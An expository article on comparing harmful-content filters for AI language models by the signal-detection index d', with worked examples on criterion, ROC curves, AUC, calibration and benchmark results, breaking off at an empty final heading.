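# Comparing harmful-content filters by the sensitivity index d', and when its equal-variance assumption fails

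## Scores, thresholds and the definition of d'

The sensitivity index d' (read "d prime") measures how well a detector separates two kinds of thing. It is the distance between the detector's average readings for the two kinds, measured in standard deviations of the readings within each kind. A value of 0 means that the detector cannot separate them, and larger values mean less overlap between the two sets of readings. The index comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar sets and human observers.

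Developers place safety filters around AI language models. A filter is a classifier that scores a prompt, a response or a whole exchange for harmfulness, and blocks or flags it when the score passes a threshold. If one filter catches more harmful content than another, it may be better at telling harmful content from harmless, or it may just have a lower threshold, in which case it probably blocks more harmless content too. The index d' is meant to measure that ability separately from the threshold.

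### From a score to a decision

Iris Content Guard, for example, is a filter that the AI company Reflection released in 2026. For each user request or assistant response, it returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm (fraud, biological weapons, self-harm and so on). By default, it flags an item when the highest score reaches a threshold of 0.5. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, advise users to treat 0.5 as a starting point and to choose their own threshold using a labelled sample of their conversations.

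Many other filters are language models that write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" without a score, but a score can be calculated from the model's token probabilities. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ovalle and colleagues divide the probability of the tokens for a harmful verdict by the total probability of the tokens for harmful and safe verdicts. If the harmful verdict has a probability of 0.30 and the safe one 0.10, the score is 0.75.

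Given a score and a threshold, every item has one of four outcomes. The counts below are from the Iris test set of 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests, with the threshold set to the lowest value that flags at most 5% of the safe requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (1,479) | Hits: 1,162 | Misses: 317 |
| Safe requests (1,716) | False alarms: at most 85 | Correct rejections: at least 1,631 |

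Two rates summarize the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 1,162 out of 1,479, or 78.6%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The false-alarm rate, F, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of safe items that the filter flags, here about 5%. The miss and correct-rejection rates are just 1 − H and 1 − F. The pair (F, H) is the filter's operating point at that threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed Iris to flag 10% of safe requests, it caught 88.6% of the harmful ones.

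The hit rate is the fraction of harmful items flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of harmless items flagged, so neither depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Both are needed to judge a filter, because one that flags everything has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%. Wixted (2026) gives a similar example from human memory in *Signal Detection Theory*. A person who studies 25 faces and later says yes, they saw that one, to all 25 may have an excellent memory, or may remember none of them and have a habit of saying yes. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a test that also includes new faces.

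### Radar operators and psychologists

Radar operators faced the same problem when they had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) put it in general form in *The theory of signal detectability*. An observer receives a voltage that varies over time and must decide whether it comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. They sought the best method for deciding and a receiver that would carry it out. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the work to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematics and Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. John Swets and David Green extended Tanner's ideas, and their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* became the standard account.

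Signal detection theory was useful to psychologists because they had been measuring sensitivity largely by hits. Since Gustav Fechner's work of 1860 they had understood that the same stimulus produces a slightly different sensation each time, so that errors give information about how far apart two stimuli feel. But they had no good way to allow for a person's willingness to say yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) collects cases where this willingness mattered. People seemed to need a stronger stimulus to recognise swear words than neutral words, which some psychologists attributed to a perceptual defence against unpleasant material but which could equally be due to caution, since wrongly reporting a swear word is embarrassing. Factory inspectors find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to reject an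 item rather than because they see less well, and the two causes call for different remedies. Radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that colleagues read the same X-ray differently, until they learned that part of the disagreement came from how much evidence each of them required.

A filter's threshold corresponds to how much evidence the radiologist requires. Nobody can observe a radiologist's internal reading, but the filter's operator can usually log its score.

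### Two bell curves and one threshold

Combining the two rates into one index requires a model of the scores. Suppose a filter's scores on safe items (the safe distribution) follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ, and its scores on harmful items (the harmful distribution) follow another with a higher mean, μ₁, and the same σ. The filter flags every item that scores above a threshold t.

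Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. Its inverse, z, turns a rate back into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(90%) = 1.28, z(1%) = −2.33, and z(50%) = 0 because half the distribution lies below its mean.

The false-alarm rate is the share of the safe distribution above t. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, that share equals Φ((μ₀ − t)/σ), and applying z to both sides gives

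z(F) = (μ₀ − t)/σ.

The same reasoning for harmful items gives

z(H) = (μ₁ − t)/σ.

Subtracting the first from the second, the threshold cancels:

d' = z(H) − z(F) = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ.

The left side of the equation uses two rates that can be counted at a single threshold. The right side is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which does not depend on the threshold t. This result assumes that both distributions are normal with equal variance. If the variances differ, a filter's d' changes with its threshold.

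Averaging the two z values instead of subtracting them recovers what d' leaves out. The criterion, c, is minus half their sum:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2 = [t − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2]/σ.

The criterion c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means. At the midpoint, c is 0 and the filter misses harmful items at the same rate as it flags safe ones. When c is negative, the filter flags items more readily.

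Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate the model with means of 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold at 0.5. Then 30.85% of the lower distribution and 93.32% of the upper one exceed the threshold. These proportions have z values of −0.5 and 1.5, so d' is 2, the distance between the means, and c is −0.5. Wixted compares two people in a memory test who both have a d' of 2. The first recognises 84% of old faces and mistakes 16% of new ones for old. The second has rates of 98% and 50%. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. A researcher using percent correct would conclude that the second has the worse memory, but under the model they differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

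### A filter that catches 90% at a 1% false-alarm rate

A filter with H = 90% and F = 1% has d' = 1.28 − (−2.33) = 3.61. If the safe distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the harmful distribution has mean 3.61 and the threshold is 2.33.

Suppose the operator wants to block only one safe user in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. The threshold must rise to 3.09, since z(0.1%) = −3.09. The distributions don't change, so d' is still 3.61 and z(H) = 3.61 − 3.09 = 0.52, which gives a hit rate of about 70%. The table adds a looser setting for comparison. Its last column gives the share of correct decisions on a test set that is half safe and half harmful.

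| Threshold | F | H | c | d' | Correct, half-and-half test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 99% | −0.52 | 3.61 | 94.5% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 90% | 0.52 | 3.61 | 94.5% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 70% | 1.29 | 3.61 | 85% |

With 10,000 safe items and 1,000 harmful ones, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 90 false alarms and lets about 200 more harmful items through. The index d' does not measure whether this is a good trade.

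It depends on the costs of the two errors and on the base rate, and the theory gives an exact rule for combining them. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the threshold that does best on average. Measured from the midpoint, it is

c = (1/d') × [ln(safe items per harmful item) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)].

The two terms can favor opposite thresholds. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, missing a bomb would be a disaster, which favors a low threshold, but bombs are extremely rare, which favors a high one. For the filter above, if both kinds of error are equally costly and safe and harmful items are equally common, the best threshold is the midpoint, where H is 96.4% and F is 3.6%. If only 1% of items are harmful and the costs stay equal, the best c rises to 1.27. This is almost exactly the strict setting in the bottom row of the table, so an operator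 could have good reason to accept its 70% hit rate.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Moving the threshold through its whole range traces a curve of H against F. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from the radar work. A filter that cannot separate the two kinds of item has the diagonal H = F as its curve, and a good filter's curve bends towards the top left corner, where H is 100% and F is 0. In the equal-variance normal model, each value of d' has one curve, and the threshold determines the point on it. Landy notes that the curve is even simpler when z(H) is plotted against z(F). Since z(H) = z(F) + d', it becomes a straight line with slope 1, and d' is its height where z(F) is 0.

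The two operating points for Iris on requests give only a mild check on this, because their thresholds are near each other. The pair (5%, 78.6%) yields a d' of 2.44 and (10%, 88.6%) yields 2.49, so both lie close to a single curve of constant d'.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, from 0.5 for the diagonal to 1 for perfect separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Landy proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each score among the harmful items. A strip's height is the share of harmful items with that score, and its length, measured from the curve to the right-hand edge, is 1 − F, the share of safe items that score lower. The total area of the strips is therefore the chance that a random safe item scores below a harmful one, averaged over all harmful items.

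From here it is a short step to d'. Draw one harmful score and one safe score independently and subtract. The difference is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₀, and because the variances of independent quantities add, its standard deviation is σ√2. The harmful item wins when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

AUC = Φ(d'/√2).

A d' of 1 gives an AUC of 0.760, a d' of 2 gives 0.921, and the filter with a d' of 3.61 has an AUC of 0.995. AUC changes little when d' is already high. Increasing d' from 3 to 4 raises the AUC only from 0.983 to 0.998, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same increase raises the hit rate from 75% to 95%.

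AUC can be calculated without the normal model that the formula assumes. Given scores for labelled items, it is the proportion of all pairs of one harmful and one safe item in which the harmful item scores higher, so it depends only on the order of the scores. For this reason, Wixted calls AUC a largely model-free measure and often the more robust choice for practical purposes.

### Computing d' from counts

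In practice H and F are fractions of a finite test set. In Landy's example, there are 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials, so H is 78.3%, F is 35%, and d' is 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.17.

The method fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A good filter often produces such a rate on a small test set by flagging no safe items. A common remedy is to add half an item to both cells of the row with the extreme rate only. Landy also describes a procedure that Michael Hautus suggested as less biased, which adds half an item to all four cells of the table whether or not a rate is extreme. In the example, this lowers d' to 1.15.

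When there are no false alarms, though, much of the value of d' comes from the correction, whichever one is used. Zero flags among 1,000 safe items become a false-alarm rate of 0.5/1,001, for which z is −3.29. With 10,000 items, the rate is 0.5/10,001 and z is −3.89. For the same hit rate, d' is therefore 0.6 higher on the longer test. Some rise is reasonable, because a clean record over 10,000 items is better evidence than one over 1,000, but its size depends on the half item that the correction adds.

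## The argument for comparing filters by d'

Published comparisons usually report each filter's performance at a single preset threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of 19 filters from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other developers, gives recall, the false-alarm rate and F1 for their yes-or-no verdicts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, leads with F1 averaged over three datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

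A filter may have low recall or F1 because it separates harmful from safe content poorly, which calls for a better filter, or just because its threshold is high, which can be fixed by lowering it. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that F1 does not show where the errors come from, so it also plots recall against the share of safe content that each filter allows. But if one filter has higher recall and another has fewer false alarms, the plot alone does not show which separates the content better, and d' is meant to provide that comparison.

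### Fourteen filters at their preset thresholds

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open filters on 79,331 texts, 43,393 of them harmful, in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They ranked the filters by recall because they considered missing harmful content riskier than flagging safe content. Qwen Guard ranked first, catching 84% of the harmful texts. Llama Guard caught 33% and GPT-OSS Safeguard 25%, though both are several times larger than Qwen Guard. The researchers called such low-recall filters dangerously conservative.

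A filter that flagged every text would have come first in this ranking. Ranking by F1 instead would not help much. More than half of the texts are harmful, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.71, higher than that of eight of the 14 filters.

The researchers did not report false-alarm rates, but these can be calculated from recall and precision. ShieldGemma, for instance, caught 45.5% of the harmful texts, or about 19,740. Its precision was 82.2%, so it flagged about 24,010 texts in all. About 4,270 of those were safe. There were 35,938 safe texts, so its false-alarm rate was 12%. The table shows the same calculation for six of the filters, with the resulting d' and c.

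| Filter | H (recall) | F | F1 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84% | 46% | 0.76 | 1.09 | −0.45 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 0.76 | 1.24 | −0.13 |
| WildGuard | 74% | 33% | 0.73 | 1.07 | −0.10 |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 0.59 | 1.07 | 0.65 |
| Llama Guard | 33% | 11% | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.07 |

WildGuard ranks third by recall and ShieldGemma eleventh, yet they have the same d'. According to the equal-variance model, if an operator lowered ShieldGemma's threshold until the filter flagged 33% of safe texts, it would catch 74% of harmful ones, matching WildGuard on both rates. Llama Guard also has a high threshold, but its d' is lower, and the model predicts that it would catch only 64% of harmful texts at the same false-alarm rate.

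Harsh and colleagues' preference for recall is still reasonable for users who cannot move a filter's threshold. As shipped, ShieldGemma misses more than half of the harmful texts, and a good d' does not help those users. It matters to operators who can move the threshold, for example by calculating a score from the token probabilities.

One of the filters, Qwen Guard, also allows a check on whether d' stays the same when the threshold moves, because it writes one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, and Qwen Guard ranked first. If they had counted it as safe, its recall would have been 47% and it would have ranked tenth. Its d' is 1.40 when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 1.09 when it counts as safe, which would rank it first or fourth by d'. A ranking by d' therefore also depends on this choice, though less. On the Iris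 test set, d' changed less for a larger version of the filter. The figures that Ovalle and colleagues published imply a d' on requests of 1.64 when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 1.57 when it counts as safe. On responses, the values are 2.06 and 2.12.

### Refusals under different instructions

Some experimental evidence suggests that ability and readiness to flag can vary separately, though it comes from chat models that refuse requests rather than from filters. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request.

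The prompts came in eight families, each with a different priority:

- answering directly
- refusing harmful requests
- clarifying unclear ones
- relying on sufficient evidence
- obeying higher-ranking instructions
- distrusting instructions inside quoted text
- offering safe alternatives
- treating harmful text as material to analyse

Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. In the refusal family, vague prompts only told the model to put safety first, explicit prompts described which requests to refuse, and explicit prompts with a fallback also described what to do in doubtful cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

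Ten of the thirteen models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. They answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and XSTest. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost more to run, so they answered only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest. A small language model then classified each response as a refusal or as one of five other behaviours, without access to the request or the system prompt.

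The models' d' ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system prompt mainly moved the criterion, c. Average c was 0.553 with prompts that put answering first and 0.302 with prompts that put refusal first, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. Average d' differed less, from 2.46 with the answering prompts to 2.25 with the evidence prompts, and most other pairs of prompt families showed no significant difference.

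Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse but not noticeably better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Average c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit prompts and 0.363 with explicit prompts and a fallback, while average d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 respectively. A model with exactly these average values would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones with vague prompts, and 80% and 5.8% with explicit prompts and a fallback. An evaluator who tested only unsafe requests might conclude that the clearer prompt had helped the model recognise harm.

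Gupta and Tanwisuth measured each effect's size by partial η², which is the variation a factor accounts for divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. They repeated the analysis on two subsets because the models had answered different numbers of requests.

| Data | Prompt family: c | Prompt family: d' | Clarity: c | Clarity: d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | .286 | .080 | .188 | .014 |
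| Ten models, the same 850 requests | .360 | .063 | .260 | .002 |
| All 13 models, the same 28 requests | .215 | .060 | .098 | .013 |

The effect on c is the larger one in every row, so the unequal samples do not explain the main result, but they do make the d' values of individual models hard to compare. Only eight of the 28 shared requests were unsafe. If a model refuses six of the eight instead of seven, its d' falls by almost 0.5, more than the gap between many of the models. Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that d' depends on which requests a study includes and how difficult they are.

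They also point out that their ROC curves are assumed rather than measured. They computed each model's average d' and drew the curve that the equal-variance formula gives for it. d' stayed nearly constant, but this doesn't confirm equal variance, because the criterion moved by only about 0.25. If the harmful distribution were 25% wider than the safe one, a shift of that size would change d' by only about 0.06, too little to notice in these data.

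Finally, a model that recognises a dangerous request but offers a safe alternative instead of refusing counts as having missed it. The automatic classifier was also unreliable for such answers. When a person labelled 105 responses, the classifier matched the person's label on 18 of the 21 refusals but only five of the 27 responses labelled safe help.

### Deciding when to act

The same separation is useful for agents, which are language models that can use tools. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a benchmark on which a model must decide whether a request needs a tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies (the average of the hit and correct-rejection rates) of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it was needed, while Phi called it on most requests, including many that did not need it. The two models were about equally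 good at distinguishing requests that needed the tool from those that did not. The accuracy scores do not show that Gemma would do better by calling the tool more often and Phi by calling it less often.

The criterion c measures a filter's threshold from the midpoint between a benchmark's own two groups of examples, so the same value on two benchmarks can stand for different amounts of evidence. ShieldGemma's c of 0.65, for example, describes its threshold only relative to Harsh and colleagues' texts. To get a common zero, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule gives each question an evidence score from −3 to 3, according to how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. They fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score. The curve's slope is the model's sensitivity,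 and the score at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's criterion. Most of the 44 open models they tested were reluctant to act.

They then tried to move the criterion alone. They found a direction in a model's internal activations associated with answering "yes" rather than "no", and added it while the model ran. Next they trained four models to imitate their own altered versions. The criterion moved towards acting in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity. On six other benchmarks, the criterion c moved the same way in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored. AUC, available on five of the six, stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value. Accuracy generally rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and fell or barely changed where it had already been too ready to act. The lack of a significant change does not prove that sensitivity stayed the same.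 A stricter test ruled out a sizeable shift in sensitivity on the physical questions for two of the four models, but was inconclusive for the other two.

Some interventions that seem as though they should affect only the criterion also change sensitivity. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports an experiment with paired tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should stop or ask, with abstaining counted as the "yes" response. Adding a detailed instruction to be careful lowered c for all three models tested. For Claude Opus 4.7, d' hardly changed (1.73 to 1.77), but it rose from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) expected temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to shift only the criterion when models answered factual questions. In three models, raising the temperature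 from 0.1 to 2 did move c, but it also raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.15.

A filter's threshold is a clearer case than any of these. A prompt or a temperature setting acts on the model while it is producing its response, so it can change the evidence itself. Moving a threshold doesn't change the scores the operator has already logged, so the filter's ability to separate content doesn't depend on the threshold. However, d' calculated at one threshold may not measure that ability correctly.

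### The five premises

The argument for ranking filters by d' has five premises:

1. Each filter gives every item one score, and the scale of the score does not matter.
2. On some common scale, the scores of safe items and the scores of harmful items are both normally distributed.
3. The two distributions have equal variance.
4. The test items represent what the filter will meet in use.
5. Overall separation is what a deployer needs.

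If all five are true, the filter with the higher d' is the better one.

A filter that gives each item a single score has a single ROC curve. The scale of the scores does not matter because only their order determines which items a threshold can separate. If an operator squares all of a filter's scores and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, the filter flags exactly the same items. Two filters' hit and false-alarm rates are therefore just as comparable when a score of 0.7 means different things for each. The same is true of a d' calculated from those rates, but not of one calculated from the means and standard deviations of the raw scores. The single-score premise excludes filters with several thresholds. For instance, the developers of Iris suggest that teams can set a different threshold for each of its 14 category scores, and a filter used this way has no single threshold to sweep.

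The assumption of normality justifies using z to turn rates into distances. Some change of scale can make any one continuous distribution normal, but d' requires the same change to work for both safe and harmful items. Two normal distributions of equal variance can produce any single pair of rates, so one pair cannot show whether this requirement is met. A d' calculated from one operating point may therefore be misleading without any sign of trouble. At their default settings, Iris and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both have a d' of about 2.5 on requests, from which the model predicts that each would catch about 80% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ovalle and colleagues found that Iris caught 78.6% and DeepSeek, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, only 46.6%.

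Normality makes the plot of z(H) against z(F) a straight line, and equal variance fixes its slope at 1, so a single measured operating point determines the whole line. The comparison of WildGuard with ShieldGemma depends on this because they operate at very different false-alarm rates. If the variances differ, each filter's d' changes with its threshold, and the ranking may depend on where the developers set the thresholds. Unequal variance is one possible reason Qwen Guard's d' changed from 1.09 to 1.40.

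Taken together, the premises about scores, normality and variance give the formula

H = Φ(z(F) + d').

At any false-alarm rate, a higher d' means a higher hit rate, so the ROC curves of two filters never cross. With a d' of 1.24, Nemotron Safety should catch more harmful texts than WildGuard at every false-alarm rate: 79% against 74% when both flag 33% of safe texts, and 34% against 28% when both flag 5%. The main attraction of d' is that a deployer can choose between the filters without knowing the costs of errors or the base rate, although both are needed to choose a threshold. If the scores themselves are available, it is safer to compare hit rates directly at the same false-alarm rate, as Ovalle and colleagues did. The formula can be used to make that comparison when only one pair of rates has been published for each filter.

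The premise about test items is needed to apply a benchmark result to actual use. The base rate can differ between the two, but the mix of items within the safe group and within the harmful group has to be similar. All the safe texts in Harsh and colleagues' test come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, and they counted a text as safe if an automatic toxicity score was 0.5 or less. About four in five of these texts scored above 0.3, so the filters had to separate harmful texts from many borderline ones. This probably helps explain why no filter in the table has a d' above 1.24. The order of filters can also change with the test. GPT-OSS Safeguard has a d' of 0.78 on these texts, below Qwen Guard's 1.09. On the Iris requests its d' is about 2.1, above the 1.6 of the larger Qwen Guard, though the instructions given to GPT-OSS Safeguard also differed. In use, the mix can change because attackers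 look for wordings that a filter misses.

The last premise is that the filter with better separation is the better filter. If the other premises held exactly, this one would add little about error rates, because the filter with the higher d' would catch more harmful content at every false-positive rate. It matters more when they hold only roughly, because the two ROC curves can then cross. A deployer who can tolerate blocking only one safe user in a thousand needs the filter that catches more harmful content at that rate, regardless of which has better overall separation.

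d' also treats all missed items as equally serious. WildGuard and ShieldGemma have the same d', and each caught 96% of the texts about suicide and self-harm. But WildGuard caught 97% of the violent texts to ShieldGemma's 70%, and 56% of the profanity to ShieldGemma's 14%. A children's service and a crisis line could reasonably disagree about how much those differences matter.

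## Skewed scores and the three ways of computing d'

Researchers calculate d' in three ways and call each result d'. The results agree when the scores of safe and harmful items are both normal with equal variance. But many filters' scores cluster near 0 and 1, and the three methods can then give quite different values for the same filter on the same test set.

### Three calculations with one name

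The operating-point d' is z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates at one threshold. The figures above for WildGuard and ShieldGemma are operating-point values.

The means-based d' is the difference between the mean scores of harmful and safe items, divided by the standard deviation the two groups share. If their standard deviations differ, the divisor is often their root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the two variances.

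The AUC-based d' is √2·z(AUC). It reverses the formula AUC = Φ(d'/√2).

| Calculation | Does it change with the threshold? | Does it change with the scale of the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-point d' | Yes, unless both distributions are normal with equal variance | No |
| Means-based d' | No | Yes |
| AUC-based d' | No | No |

In the last column, we assume the threshold is rescaled along with the scores, as in the earlier example of squaring them. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) note in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that the ROC curve stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling, meaning one that keeps unequal scores unequal and in the same order. If both distributions are normal with different variances, the AUC-based value is the index d_a rather than a true d'.

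### The same scores on three scales

Suppose a filter's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for safe items and 2 for harmful ones. All three calculations then give a d' of 2.

Raising e to the power of the log-odds converts each score to odds, p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become odds of 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, so the symmetrical bell curves gain long right tails. If log-odds are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the odds is e^(μ + σ²/2), and their standard deviation is that mean times √(e^(σ²) − 1). The table shows the results for the odds and for the probability p.

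| Scale | Mean, safe | Mean, harmful | SD, safe | SD, harmful | Means-based d' | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.921 |
| Odds | 1.65 | 12.18 | 2.16 | 15.97 | 0.92 | 0.921 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 2.01 | 0.921 |

On the odds scale, the means differ by 10.53 and the root mean square of the standard deviations is 11.40, so the means-based d' falls to 0.92. But the filter is no worse than before. Thresholds of 1 in log-odds, 2.72 in odds and 0.73 in probability all flag the same items, with a hit rate of 84.1% and a false-alarm rate of 15.9%. The ranking is also unchanged, so the AUC-based d' is still 2.

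The equal-variance model fits this filter perfectly, even though the two distributions of odds are badly skewed and one has seven times the spread of the other. Skew on one scale is therefore not enough to reject d', which requires only that a single rescaling can make both distributions normal with equal variance.

### Looking for the right scale

*The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, on medical tests, states the normal model in a weaker form, in which some increasing transformation of the test result is normal in both groups. According to *Quantifying how diagnostic test accuracy depends on threshold in a meta-analysis*, taking logarithms is often a reasonable approximation when test results are positive numbers, many of which have a distribution with a long right tail.

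With enough labelled scores, trying one transformation after another is unnecessary. If F(x) is the share of safe items that score above x, replacing each score x with −z(F(x)) makes the safe scores normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever their original distribution. A score that 16% of safe items exceed becomes 1, and one that 2.3% exceed becomes 2.

Any other increasing rescaling that keeps the safe scores normal differs from this one only by a shift or stretch, so it cannot change the shape of the harmful distribution or its spread relative to the safe one. The model therefore holds if the harmful scores also form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is then d'. A bell curve of a different width means unequal variance, which shows up in the zROC slope. If the harmful scores form two humps, perhaps because half of the harmful items are blatant and half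 are well disguised, no increasing rescaling will make both distributions normal.

Such failures are possible because the normal model covers only a small family of ROC curves. Gneiting and Vogel prove that any curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that never falls is the ROC curve of some pair of distributions. They also found that curves built from beta distributions fitted several medical and meteorological datasets better than the normal model's curves did, especially when they required the curves to be concave.

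### Why scores pile up near 0 and 1

Published histograms of filter scores rarely look like bell curves. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers nine filters tested on 12 datasets. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a more extreme case. A filter for text and images that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1.

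Part of the pile-up comes from the probability scale. Log-odds of 3, 6 and 9 correspond to probabilities of 0.953, 0.9975 and 0.9999, so equal steps in log-odds become smaller and smaller steps in probability.

A good filter can also justifiably give probabilities near 0 or 1. A filter is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the items that it gives a probability of 0.8 are harmful. Under the equal-variance model, on a test set that is half safe and half harmful, the log-odds of a calibrated filter have means of −d'²/2 and d'²/2 and a standard deviation of d'. For the filter with a d' of 3.61 from the earlier example, the means would be −6.5 and 6.5. It would give 70% of harmful items a probability above 0.99 and 70% of safe items a probability below 0.01. The histogram of these probabilities would have two spikes, even though the equal-variance model held exactly. Their means-based d' would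 be about 5.8, so the close agreement on the probability scale in the table above was a coincidence.

Many filters are more confident than they should be. Liu and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. WildGuard had the lowest average error among the filters they tested on user requests, at 14.4%.

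A poorly calibrated filter can still rank content well, though. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 filters by the area under the precision-recall curve, which on a given test set depends only on how the filter ranks the items. The largest Qwen3Guard had the highest average area, 94.1%, but a calibration error of 13.8%. The researchers' own filter, LLaDA-Guard, had an area of 92.7% and an error of 8.8%.

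A filter that ranks responses well can still have a low F1 at a fixed threshold. On responses from the SafeRLHF dataset, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an area of 90.9% but an F1 of only 0.26 at a threshold of 0.5, which suggests that most harmful responses scored below 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that the F1 of a larger ShieldGemma model and of Llama Guard 3 peaked at thresholds around 0.1.

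To see how extreme scores arise, Lek and colleagues also revealed each request to the filters a tenth at a time and recalculated the score after each step. When a suspicious fragment such as "credit card details" appeared, the scores of filters that predict a verdict word often jumped from low to near-certainty. LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually. This score is the log-probability of the text given the label "unsafe" minus its log-probability given the label "safe". If the two labels are equally likely beforehand, this difference is the log-odds that the text is unsafe.

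### When extreme scores mean worse ranking

In other cases, the scores are extreme and the ranking itself is also worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as a safety filter and ran it with and without written reasoning. Many of its scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7 without reasoning, but most lay below 0.1 or above 0.9 with it. In one example, another Llama model raised the probability it gave to a safe text being unsafe from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Reasoning raised the trained filter's average accuracy, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the filter caught only 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

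Chegini and colleagues blame the extreme scores, but this can't be the whole explanation. If reasoning had only pushed the scores towards the nearer end without changing their order, the hit rate at 1% would have stayed the same. Reasoning must also have moved some safe items above harmful ones or given them equal scores. The researchers plotted log-odds for a different model, QwQ-32B. With reasoning, both distributions had heavier tails and more safe items received very high scores, which suggests that at least part of the cause was safe items moving above harmful ones.

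The trained filter's results on XSTest responses show that an operating-point d' can be badly misleading. With reasoning and the default threshold, the filter caught 97.4% of harmful responses at a false-alarm rate of 17.9%, which gives a d' of 2.86. From that d', the equal-variance model predicts a hit rate of 89% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual hit rate was 2.6%, because more than 5% of the safe responses scored at least as high as nearly all the harmful ones.

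### What ties and rounding destroy

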